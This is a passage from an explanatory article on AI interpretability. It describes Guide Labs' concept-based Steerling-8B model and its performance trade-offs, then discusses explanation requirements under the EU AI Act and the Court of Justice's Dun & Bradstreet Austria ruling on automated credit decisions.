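In 2026, Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs tried to extend this approach to language models. They built explanation into the training of Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. A labelling system first tagged more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 named concepts. They then trained the model with its internal state passing through a concept module just before the layer that scores possible words. Each word's score is the exact sum of contributions from the named concepts and from a remainder they don't cover. A user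 can strengthen or suppress a concept and see how the text changes.

The design also deals with one weakness of direct querying. Training regularly includes text with masked tokens, so masking a word to test its effect gives the model a familiar kind of input.

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which had used roughly two to 16 times as much computing power in training. This comparison can't show how much interpretability reduces performance, because the models differed in both interpretability and computing power. Their scaling experiments are more informative because they trained models with and without the concept module over a thousandfold range of computing power. The module reduced performance by a small amount that stayed the same as scale increased, while their measures of interpretability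 improved.

These results are evidence against the idea that interpretability must involve bigger trade-offs as models grow. But they come from the company that built the model, and eight billion parameters is small compared with the most capable systems. The exact sum also explains only the last stage of the calculation. A user can see that a concept raised a word's score, but a conventional transformer computed how active the concept was, and explaining that computation brings back the problems of post-hoc methods.

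### When the law requires an explanation

EU law can require an explanation, but it doesn't specify which attribution method to use when several give valid answers. Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. Under Article 86, people significantly affected by certain decisions based on these systems have a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The section containing Article 13 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I (Council of the EU, 2026). Article 86 isn't in a postponed section, so it appears to apply from the general date of 2 August 2026, although the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed. Data-protection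 law already gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU Court of Justice considered the case of a woman whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release, states that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. The Court did not accept a complex formula alone as enough, and suggested that it may help to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A lender can find that out by querying the model. If two attributions are both valid, the lender should therefore explain how the model used the applicant's data and which changes would have altered the decision, since a list of SHAP values alone may not enable the applicant to challenge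 it.
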